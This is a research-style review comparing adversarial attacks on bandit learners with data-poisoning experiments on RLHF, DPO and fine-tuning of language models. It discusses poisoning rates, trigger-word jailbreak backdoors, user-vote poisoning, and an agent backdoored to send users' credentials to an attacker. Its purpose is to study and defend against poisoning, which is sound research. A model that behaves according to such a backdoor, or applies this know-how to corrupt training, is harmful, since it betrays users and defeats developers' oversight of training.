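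Some experiments include an attacker in the training loop, but the learner is much simpler. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) simulates 2,000 rounds, and in each one the adversary sees the chosen pair and its result before deciding whether to flip the label. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) adds an adversarial annotator to online preference learning for simulated walking and running. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study online RLHF with one comparison per episode and a cap on the total number of flips. They test their algorithm under four attacks, but they focus on defence, and their theory assumes rewards that are linear in known features.

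Experiments with language models have the opposite gap. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can poison a model by prompting it to choose at random between a true and a false statement, then upvoting the response when it gives the false one. An attack on a deployed chatbot might begin this way, but the experiments use a fixed training dataset. Hillel and colleagues note that developers repeatedly retrain models on user feedback, and that targeted manipulation of this loop is under-explored.

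The closest thing to a multi-round experiment is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data and then the preference data to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each training stage happens once, and the attacker chooses all the poisoned data in advance.

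In the small model Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning left no working backdoor after clean DPO training. Poisoning both 0.5% of those examples and 1% of the DPO pairs made the backdoor work on every triggered prompt, while poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone made it work on 92.8%. The percentages are of different datasets, so the last two attacks may have used different numbers of poisoned examples.

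Sanderson and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B in three stages: fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a reward model. When only the DPO stage was clean, it largely suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning, and poisoning the reward model afterwards did not restore the backdoor. If clean rounds of iterative DPO had the same effect, an attacker would have to keep poisoning new rounds to hold the model at the target, rather than rely on a few early alterations as the attacks on UCB do.

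## How much poison have language-model experiments needed?

In most experiments on language models, the attacker poisons a fixed dataset before training starts, and the researchers look for the poisoning rate at which the model's behaviour changes. The rates they find range from less than 1% to 50%. Much of the spread has two causes. Hiding the bad behaviour behind a secret trigger takes far less poison than changing how the model responds to every prompt. It also takes less poison to change which response a model prefers than to change what it writes.

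### The first estimate was 5%

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to harmful prompts and labels the more harmful response as better. The annotator wants a universal backdoor, one that works for any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons.

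The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller version scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut this to 42.5% when the prompt contained the trigger. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would have missed the poisoning.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, for the final stage. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when the attacker poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder, or if PPO made two passes over the data (epochs) instead of one. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF tolerates some poison because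 it already has to work despite frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned conversations in the supervised fine-tuning data, which helped the attacker, though they state that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues got a different result with newer models and the same preference dataset. When they kept the fine-tuning data clean and flipped 5% of the reward model's comparisons, PPO produced almost no backdoor. When they also poisoned 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples used in fine-tuning, the attack worked on the larger models, though not on Qwen3 1.7B. An attacker who controls only the preference labels may therefore need to flip more than 5% of them.

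### DPO takes less poison, especially with chosen pairs

DPO has no separate reward model, so a false label acts on the policy directly. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated the trigger attack with DPO on the same dataset and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared an attacker who poisons random pairs with one who first trains a copy of the model on clean data and uses it to find the most influential pairs. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the poisoned models' responses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 after five epochs:

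| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs, about | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, 212 chosen pairs did as much damage as 1,700 random ones, but only after long training. After two epochs, the chosen pairs gave a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random pairs. The result also depends on the model. For Mistral 7B, a poisoning rate of 0.5% had only a modest effect even after five epochs, and the large jump came at 1%. The attacker needs access to the right model too, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models.

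Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% poisoning they needed under DPO with the 4% or more needed under PPO. Most of that difference comes from choosing which pairs to poison, since poisoning random pairs took about 4% under DPO too. Choosing did not help in the same way under PPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations first, they damaged the reward model about as much as when they poisoned random ones.

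Later work also looks for the most damaging labels to flip. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of preference labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) mathematically analyses label flips in a fixed dataset for a simplified form of DPO.

Sanderson and colleagues provide better evidence that DPO itself is more vulnerable. They poisoned random pairs and kept the fine-tuning data clean. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B with DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs made the backdoor work on every prompt with the trigger, but every attack failed when they trained the same model with PPO.

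In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between DPO and PPO. Their trigger is an angry tone rather than a fixed word, and the backdoored model is meant to help angry users with violent requests. They tested it with angry phrases that were not in the training data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Gemma-2B gave harmful responses to 61.7% of these requests after DPO and 57.3% after PPO. At 10%, the rates were 76.0% and 69.2%. The models also responded harmfully to more than a fifth of normal inputs, so the trigger does not account for all of the harmful responses.

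Dutta and colleagues also tried Rando and Tramèr's trigger word under PPO, and at a poisoning rate of 1% it produced harmful responses 62.5% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 5% estimate, because the experiments differed in what they poisoned and what they measured. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, which makes their attack closer to the single-topic version. They also counted harmful responses, whereas Rando and Tramèr compared reward scores.

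DPO may not be weaker than RLHF against every target. The theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that, as the target policy gets further from the reference model, DPO keeps the model closer to the reference than RLHF does.

No single poisoning rate separates safe datasets from unsafe ones. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 22 models in eight scenarios, poisoning the preference data and leaving the fine-tuning data clean. It found a log-linear relation between the poisoning rate and the strength of the attack, so the effect changes steadily with the rate. An estimate such as 5% therefore depends partly on how strong an effect must be to count as success. Larger models were not consistently more resistant.

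### Attacks without a trigger

A trigger helps the attacker because honest annotators never use it, so no honest label contradicts the false ones. Bandit attacks lack this advantage because they aim to make the learner follow the target in almost every round.

Attacks without a trigger need much more poison. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts, they had to flip a carefully chosen 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves each label as likely to be wrong as right, so the model can no longer learn anything about harmlessness from the data. At these rates, the attacker is mostly erasing the safety training. Even random poisoning with a trigger did significantly more damage than carefully chosen flips without one.

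An attacker can do better by targeting something that honest labels rarely address. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. Their attacker adds new pairs with specially written responses, so it is more powerful than one that can only flip labels. They added 3,500 pairs to a Reddit dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 pairs to an Anthropic dataset of 44,000 (4.6%). They also put some of the written responses into the fine-tuning data, where they made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the examples.

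Training then ran for three rounds. In each round, the 11-billion-parameter model FLAN-T5 XXL generated 32 responses to every prompt and was trained on the one that the poisoned reward model ranked first. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10%. They checked only the top-ranked response to each test prompt, again chosen by the poisoned reward model, which probably makes the attack look stronger than checking a single random response would.

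By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at positive mentions, the mention appeared for at least 95% of prompts by the end. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five attempts they never appeared for more than 3% of prompts.

The attacker added no poison after the start. The effect grew because each round trained the model on the responses that the corrupted reward model scored highest, and in most experiments one round was enough to double the number of mentions the attacker wanted. For this amplification to work, the model must already produce some of those mentions. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model already produced them in more than 5.3% of its samples. That may explain why Sanderson and colleagues could not plant a backdoor through the reward model alone, because a cleanly fine-tuned model almost never complies with harmful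 requests and so gives PPO few harmful responses to reward.

### A user who can only write prompts and vote

The attackers in the experiments above can change labels or insert text into a dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues study the weaker attacker described earlier, a chatbot user who can only prompt the model and upvote the false claim when it appears.

In the main experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary feedback. The attacker wanted Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, to describe a made-up animal called a wag as real. The experiment used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from separate up and down votes instead of pairs of responses.

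Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question about wags. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed. An attacker with direct access to the training data reached 97% with the same share of poison.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues varied both in a test with fake financial news, where the model chose the false claim 34% of the time even without poison. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose it 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern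 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* for pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text. If a fixed number of poisoned examples were enough for a dataset of any size, the attack would have sublinear cost.

Other preference-training experiments don't settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. Rando and Tramèr found that one epoch of PPO with 5% poisoned data made a stronger attack than two epochs with 3%, even though PPO processes more poisoned prompts in total over the two epochs. They concluded that the share matters more. But the second epoch repeats the same poisoned examples, which is not equivalent to adding new ones.

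In *Best-of-Venom*, poisoning rates of 1% and 4.6%, or 3,500 and 2,000 added pairs, corrupted the two reward models about equally. The counts were much closer than the rates, but this is weak evidence that the count matters more, because the two attacks were not equally difficult. A clean reward model trained on the Reddit data already preferred the attacker's responses to the original winners in 65% of pairs, compared with 22% for the Anthropic data.

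Multiple-choice questions also make the attack look more powerful than it is. When Hillel and colleagues asked open-ended questions about wags or the financial news, the model still gave its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000, it gave a false answer 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the security flaw that the attacker had upvoted. Hillel and colleagues think this happened because it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

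The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With the same data about wags, the model gave false answers to 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the result for KTO, but both rates are far below 51–65%.

Hillel and colleagues also did not run the attack from start to finish. They used a script to assemble the training data, with the responses and votes already in place. In separate tests, the attacker's prompts produced the false statement 68% of the time with Zephyr, 47% with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5. Collecting a few hundred examples from a chatbot therefore looks feasible, although they did not test whether a company's filters would let those examples through.

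### Learning a preference without writing the response

An October 2026 experiment measured both preferences and written responses in the same models. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly study poisoned data that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. They apply the idea to DPO in an appendix.

The experiments started from public versions of Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B that had already been fine-tuned on clean data, and ran one epoch of DPO with a poisoning rate of 10%. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the model to express a negative view of AI without being asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed such a view and the rejected response gave similar information without it.

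| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the attacker's response, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Prefers the attacker's response, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Writes a negative response, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| Writes a negative response, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The first two rows show how often each model gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the competing response. The last two rows show how often it wrote something negative about AI in response to new prompts. Both models learned the false preference almost perfectly, but this had a limited effect on what they wrote.

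Wu and colleagues think the reason may be that DPO optimises a relative preference, which can strengthen even as both responses become less likely. In an invented example, DPO lowers the log-probability of the attacker's response from −120 to −125 and that of the other response in the pair from −110 to −150. This is a complete success by the preference measure, yet the attacker's response is about 150 times less likely than before (e^5 ≈ 148). The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the model will usually write one of those.

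A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the models may have memorised the training pairs without learning a general rule. Wu and colleagues measured preferences on those pairs but tested writing on new prompts. Testing preferences on new pairs would distinguish between the two explanations. Wu and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

Supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the attacker's response, did not have this problem. In the paper's main experiments, it produced the attacker's chosen behaviour on 82% to 100% of new inputs at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. The tasks and most of the models differed, so the comparison with DPO is rough.

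A poisoning rate high enough to corrupt a reward model, or to reverse a model's ranking of two responses, can be far too low to change the responses people see. This gap also appears with PPO. In Rando and Tramèr's results, poisoning 0.5% of the data corrupted the reward model, but changing the trained model's behaviour took 5%.

### How close the experiments come to online training

None of these experiments combines new responses from the model, several rounds of preference labels and an adaptive attacker:

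| Experiment | Training method | Trains on the model's own new responses? | Rounds of preference labels | Adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Yes | One | No |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | No | One | No, chooses pairs in advance |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Best of 32 responses, three times | Yes | One | No |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO and DPO | No | One | No |
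| Dutta and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Under PPO only | One | No |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Under PPO only | One per stage | No |
| Wu and colleagues (BenchDoor) | DPO | No | One | No |

In experiments where the model did train on its own new responses, a fixed reward model scored them, and no annotator judged them. Rando and Tramèr warn that their attack might behave differently if people labelled the model's own responses during training. They also note that the attacker could then choose prompts to suit the model under attack, which their fixed dataset did not allow.

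Honest labels on new responses might stop an attack early. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested something similar by having a clean reward model rank the poisoned language model's responses. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model rarely ranked a response with the mention the attacker wanted first, even though the poisoned model was already producing some. It began to choose such responses only once they were the majority. However, they did not train the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so they did not find out whether honest feedback would have reversed the attack.

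New labels would also give the attacker more chances to add poison. Sanderson and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B one trigger during fine-tuning and another during DPO, each at a poisoning rate of 1%. When a prompt contained both, the model behaved almost exactly as it did with the DPO trigger alone. In another test, a backdoor from the DPO stage survived a later PPO stage in which the reward model was also poisoned. An attacker who can keep adding poison may therefore be able to renew a backdoor that honest labels have weakened.

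## Can a bandit attack budget be compared with a poisoning rate?

Bandit theorems bound the total amount of feedback an attacker has to change over T rounds, for instance by O(log T). Experiments on language models usually report the share of a dataset that the attacker poisoned, such as 5%. Either figure can be converted into the other if the number of rounds or comparisons is known. The 127 flips in the dueling-bandit example are 0.013% of a million rounds, and 5% of 42,500 comparisons is about 2,100. Several other differences remain after the conversion.

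### What each figure counts

O(log T) describes how an attack's budget grows with the number of rounds T, not how large it is, so an attack with a logarithmic budget can still alter most of the feedback in a short run. A poisoning rate of 5% is a specific amount, but it doesn't show how the budget needed would grow with T.

The data also grow differently. In a bandit under attack, almost all new feedback concerns the target and needs no altering, whereas developers who enlarge a fixed dataset may add honest comparisons that count against the target. Even with a growing stream of feedback, the attack budget does not always grow sublinearly with the number of rounds. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) analyses attacks on a reinforcement-learning agent as it learns. If the attacker also has to alter the feedback on the target policy's own actions, the average budget needed per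 round may never approach zero.

The units differ as well. Jun and colleagues add up the sizes of the changes to the rewards, whereas Rangi and colleagues measure the number of attacks separately from the amount of contamination. In Jun and colleagues' UCB simulation, two pulls missed the target. Their attacker never alters the first pull of an arm, so it changed the reward for only one of the two, which counts as one attack regardless of how much it subtracted. For label flips the two measures agree, because every flip changes a result by the same amount.

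Most bandit attackers overwrite other people's feedback, while a chatbot user can only add more. Flipping a comparison changes the score more than adding one, because it removes an honest result and puts a false one in its place. Suppose the target wins 400 of 1,000 comparisons. An attacker who can flip labels needs 100 flips to tie the score at 500 to 500, which poisons 10% of the data. One who can only add comparisons needs 200 false wins to tie it at 600 to 600, which poisons 16.7%.

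Finally, the attacks have different criteria for success. The bandit attacker wants the learner to choose the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The main experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* measure how often a model gives the poisoned answer to multiple-choice questions. A backdoor attack also requires the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

### Three common measures

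Three figures together make the results easier to compare:

1. the number of comparisons that the attacker altered or added
2. their share of all comparisons
3. their share of the comparisons that bear on the target, meaning those that give the learner evidence for or against following it

In a dueling bandit, the comparisons relevant to the attack are those between the target and a rival. For a backdoor, they are the pairs whose prompts contain the trigger. For an attack meant to make a model more harmful in general, they are all the pairs about harmful requests.

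| Attack | Number | Share of all comparisons | Share of those that bear on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit with one rival, a million rounds (Lyu and colleagues' bound) | Up to 127 | 0.013% | Up to 83% |
| Trigger word, PPO (Rando and Tramèr) | About 2,100 | 5% | 100% |
| Chosen label flips with no trigger, DPO (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | About 10,600 | 25% | About 25% |
| Mentions of a company or group, Reddit data (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | 3,500 | 1% | Cannot be computed |

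The last entry would require counting the honest pairs that concern the same company or group. The third column is inferred from how each attack works.

The share of all comparisons that the bandit attack changes is almost 400 times smaller than the trigger attack's. But the bandit attack changes up to 83% of the comparisons between the target and its rival, or about half if the attacker flips only losses. Its overall share is tiny because the learner stops making those comparisons after 153 rounds. The flips without a trigger have the largest share in the second column and the smallest in the third, because every honest label in that dataset concerns harmlessness.

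### One dataset size cannot show how the cost grows

Suppose an attack on 10,000 comparisons needs at least 500 flips. That single result fits all of these patterns:

| If the number of flips is | Flips for 10,000 comparisons | Flips for a million | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 500 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Proportional to the logarithm | 500 | 750 | 0.075% |
| Proportional to the square root | 500 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
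| Proportional to the dataset | 500 | 50,000 | 5% |

The first three patterns are sublinear and the fourth is not. To tell them apart, researchers have to find the smallest dose that works at each of several dataset sizes. Showing that an attack succeeds at each size is not enough, because a much smaller dose might also have worked.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports tests on real preference data with 7 flips among 50 comparisons (14%) and 10 flips among 401 (2.5%). The researchers chose these counts themselves, so the drop in percentage doesn't show how the number of flips an attack needs scales with the size of the dataset. They picked labels to flip, took the effect of those flips as the target, and checked whether their algorithms could find the same flips again.

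### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

The pretraining study by Souly and colleagues is the closest thing to a scaling test on language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

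The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the test is fairly coarse because the smallest successful dose at every size lies between 100 and 250 documents. The dose could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the data grew 43-fold. This rules out growth with the square root of the data (6.6-fold) but not logarithmic growth (17%). The largest models were also trained on the largest datasets. If larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues suggest, their size may have offset some of the dilution.

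Their fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by keeping the model the same. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

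Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results and found that the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. At that rate, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by only about a quarter. They caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies considerably with the training setup. With 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90 across different learning rates, which set how far the model moves at each training step. During pretraining, the number also rose when each batch contained more poisoned examples, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate training steps on poisoned data.

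All these experiments used pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the poisoned text. None used preference labels.

### Why the count can stay constant without a bandit

In a bandit, the total attack budget stays low because the learner stops collecting evidence against the target arm. A dataset may contain no such evidence to begin with. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the clean text never contained the trigger phrase, so adding more clean text gave the models no examples of other behavior after that phrase.

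*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a simplified form of DPO in which the policy depends on a fixed list of features. Let G be the size of the clean training objective's gradient at the target policy, which measures how strongly clean training pushes the model away from that policy. Flipping one preference label changes G by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips to hold the model exactly at the target. If honest comparisons oppose the target on average, G and the minimum number of flips both grow in proportion to the number of honest comparisons.

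A simplified calculation, which does not come from the paper, extends this to a backdoor. Suppose that one feature marks the attacker's response to a prompt with the trigger, and that the model gives this feature a weight of c, measured from its weight in the reference model. The attacker adds k pairs in which the response with the feature wins, while m honest pairs have it losing. The rest of the dataset doesn't involve the feature. Training also charges (λ/2)·c² for the change in weight. At the minimum of the loss,

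k = m·e^(βc) + λc·(1 + e^(βc))/β.

The formula does not include the size of the rest of the dataset. If the attacker wants DPO to treat the marked response as 90% likely to win, e^(βc) must be 9. With β and λ both at 0.1, the second term is about 220, so if no honest pairs oppose the feature, 220 poisoned pairs are enough for a dataset of any size. If 0.1% of the honest pairs oppose it, the number of poisoned pairs needed grows linearly with the number of honest pairs, from about 310 for 10,000 honest pairs to about 9,200 for a million.

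The fine-tuning data in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment fits this explanation. They matched every poisoned example with one harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal. The rest was ordinary instruction data, which accounted for most of the dataset's growth, so the relevant clean examples never outnumbered the poisoned ones. In another test, they trained poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, which teach the opposite of the attacker's behaviour. Training on just 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened backdoors that had taken 90 or 180 poisoned examples to plant.

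Training on clean data after the poison can weaken an attack, even if that data is unrelated to it. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

Theoretical work also helps explain why clean data sometimes weaken an attack. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact analysis of a simple classifier. When the poisoned share falls 100-fold, a linear model needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while a model that learns its own features needs one only about 3 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with attacks needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples. However, in their analysis a trigger of fixed strength still needs a fixed share of the data. The likely reason is that every clean example varies at random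 in the direction of the trigger, so training on clean data always reduces the model's reliance on it. Clean text does not have this effect on a rare trigger phrase that it never contains.

The poisoned share matters again when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupted pretraining data worsened predictions of clean text, and that the damage followed an approximate power law in the poisoning rate. Nearly every clean document counteracts this kind of damage, much as every honest label counteracts a triggerless attack on harmlessness.

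### What a test on preference data would have to vary

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have found the smallest successful dose at several preference dataset sizes. The nearest recent replication again uses supervised fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send a user's credentials to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, with up to 3,181 of each.

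The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share did not predict which runs succeeded, but it did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because models trained on more poisoned than clean examples often misbehaved without the trigger too. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and every clean example was dated before the trigger, so none paired the trigger with normal behavior.

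Theory does not settle the question for preferences either. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* proves upper bounds on how many pairs an attacker has to add, and these grow linearly with the existing dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites this as showing that the attacker needs linearly many pairs, but an upper bound shows only that this many are enough. The lower bound for DPO does not grow with the dataset, and the attacker needs no poison if the honest data already favour the target.

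A convincing test would keep the model fixed and vary the dataset size at least 100-fold. At each size, it would increase the number of poisoned comparisons until the attack went from clearly failing to clearly succeeding, using the same definition of success throughout. It would need several random seeds, because Pallakonda and colleagues found that four otherwise identical runs near the threshold had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. It would also need to keep the learning rate and the number of passes over the data fixed, or at least vary them separately.

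The researchers would need two series of increasingly large datasets. The number of honest comparisons that bear on the target would grow with the dataset in the first series and stay fixed in the second. If the required dose stayed constant only in the second series, the absence of contradicting labels would explain the constant dose.

For online RLHF, the test would also have to vary the number of rounds separately from the number of comparisons per round, and count the new comparisons relevant to the target in each round. If that count fell as the attack began to work, the learner would be choosing the target's rivals less often, as a bandit does. If honest annotators kept comparing the target with better responses, the attacker would have to keep corrupting comparisons.

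## Does the attack become too expensive when there are countless possible responses?

The standard bandit bounds on attack cost grow with K, the number of arms. Lyu and colleagues' dueling-bandit attack takes up to about 127 flips per rival in a run of a million rounds. If a prompt had a million possible responses and each were a separate arm, the bound would be about 127 million flips, or 127 per round. The actual number of responses is far higher, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion responses of two tokens and about 10^470 of a hundred.

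Attacks on numerical rewards have the same problem. Jun and colleagues prove that a UCB learner under attack pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9(σ/Δ₀)²·log T times, where Δ₀ is the margin by which the attacker keeps those arms below the target. If σ equals Δ₀, the bound is about 126 pulls per non-target arm in a million rounds. With more than about 7,900 arms, the non-target arms could take up every round, so the theorem guarantees the attacker nothing.

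But the same reasoning would also rule out honest training. A learner that treated a million responses separately would need at least 500,000 comparisons per prompt just to see each response once, yet Asghari and colleagues trained a model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons across all prompts. Their learner must have applied what it learned about some responses to others. The bound for an attack therefore shouldn't use the number of possible responses either.

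### Classes of responses

Attackers rarely need one exact text. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker, for example, accepted any response that mentioned Coca-Cola with the desired sentiment. All other responses form a single competing class.

In the extreme case, the learner's scores would depend only on whether a response contains the mention. The problem would then have two arms, and 127 flips would be enough no matter how many responses there were. With a real reward model, the effective number of arms is somewhere between two and a million, depending on which features of a response the model has learned to use.

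The attacker can also ignore responses that nobody labels. In a run with 100,000 comparisons, annotators see at most 200,000 responses, and the attacker can flip at most 100,000 labels. The learner still has to score responses it has never seen, but it can only generalise from the labelled ones.

### Infinitely many arms

In *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, Han and Scarlett (2021) prove that an attack can succeed with a small total change to the measurements, even with infinitely many arms. A Gaussian-process bandit learner searches for the highest point of an unknown function, such as how well a robot pushes an object for each starting position and duration. It assumes that the function is smooth, so each measurement also gives information about nearby points. To make the learner choose points in a target region, the attacker alters measurements so that they fit a forged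 function.

The theorem has three conditions:

- Every point whose forged value is within Δ of the forged maximum lies in the target region, and the forged value there equals the true one.
- The forged function never differs from the true one by more than B₀.
- The forged function is as smooth as the learner assumes the true one to be.

Suppose that without an attacker, the learner chooses at most N₀ points that are more than Δ below the maximum. As in the oracle attack, this guarantee also holds in the forged problem, and the attacker alters only the measurements at such points. The total change is therefore at most B₀·N₀, a bound that no longer includes the number of arms.

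The size of the space affects the attack through N₀. For a common class of functions with smoothness ν in d dimensions, Han and Scarlett's formulas for GP-UCB, the standard algorithm, together give a bound on N₀ that grows roughly as T^(d/(2ν)). With ν = 2.5, as in their main experiments, this is T^0.2 in one dimension and T^0.8 in four. In five or more dimensions, the bound is no longer sublinear. By analogy, the amount of corruption needed to attack a reward model may depend on how many independent ways its scores can vary, rather than on how many texts it can score.

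A suitable forged function may not exist. If the true function keeps rising past the edge of the target region, the attacker has to lower the values just outside it. A smooth change would also lower the values just inside, which are the highest in the region. Attacks on such functions still worked in experiments, but they needed larger changes.

The experiments ran for 100 or 250 steps on functions with up to six dimensions. For most functions, at least one attack succeeded with a total change to the measurements on the order of the function's full range, or less. One of the attacks subtracts the same amount from every measurement outside the target region, so the attacker doesn't need to know the function.

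### Arms built from parts

A learner that chooses a route through a road network also faces a huge number of arms, because even a modest number of road segments can form exponentially many routes. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) study problems like this in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, where the learner sees a separate outcome for each part of the arm it chose. A bound that grows with the number of arms can easily exceed T in these problems. They therefore call a target polynomially attackable only if an attack with sublinear cost works once T passes a threshold that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of parts and a few related quantities.

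Their attacker reports the worst possible outcome for every part that the target doesn't use. Each alteration makes all the rival arms that contain that part look worse at once. Whether this is enough depends on the target's true reward minus the best reward that any rival could still earn if all the parts outside the target were worthless.

- If the gap is positive, the target is polynomially attackable. Against CUCB, a version of UCB for these problems, the cost is log T times a polynomial in the number of parts, the inverse of the gap and similar quantities.
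- If the gap is negative, there is a learner with low regret that no sublinear attack can make choose the target in more than half of the rounds, once T is large enough.

For routes, the gap can be positive or negative. If each segment costs between 0 and 1, and the attacker's target is a route of three segments that cost 0.9 each, the target costs 2.7 in total. A route made of two other segments can never appear to cost more than 2, so the learner will keep preferring it. In a test on a network with 1,892 nodes, the learner hardly ever took routes that the researchers had chosen to be unattackable, while the attack cost grew linearly. When the learner has to connect all the nodes at the lowest total cost, every solution uses the same number of links, and the gap is never negative.

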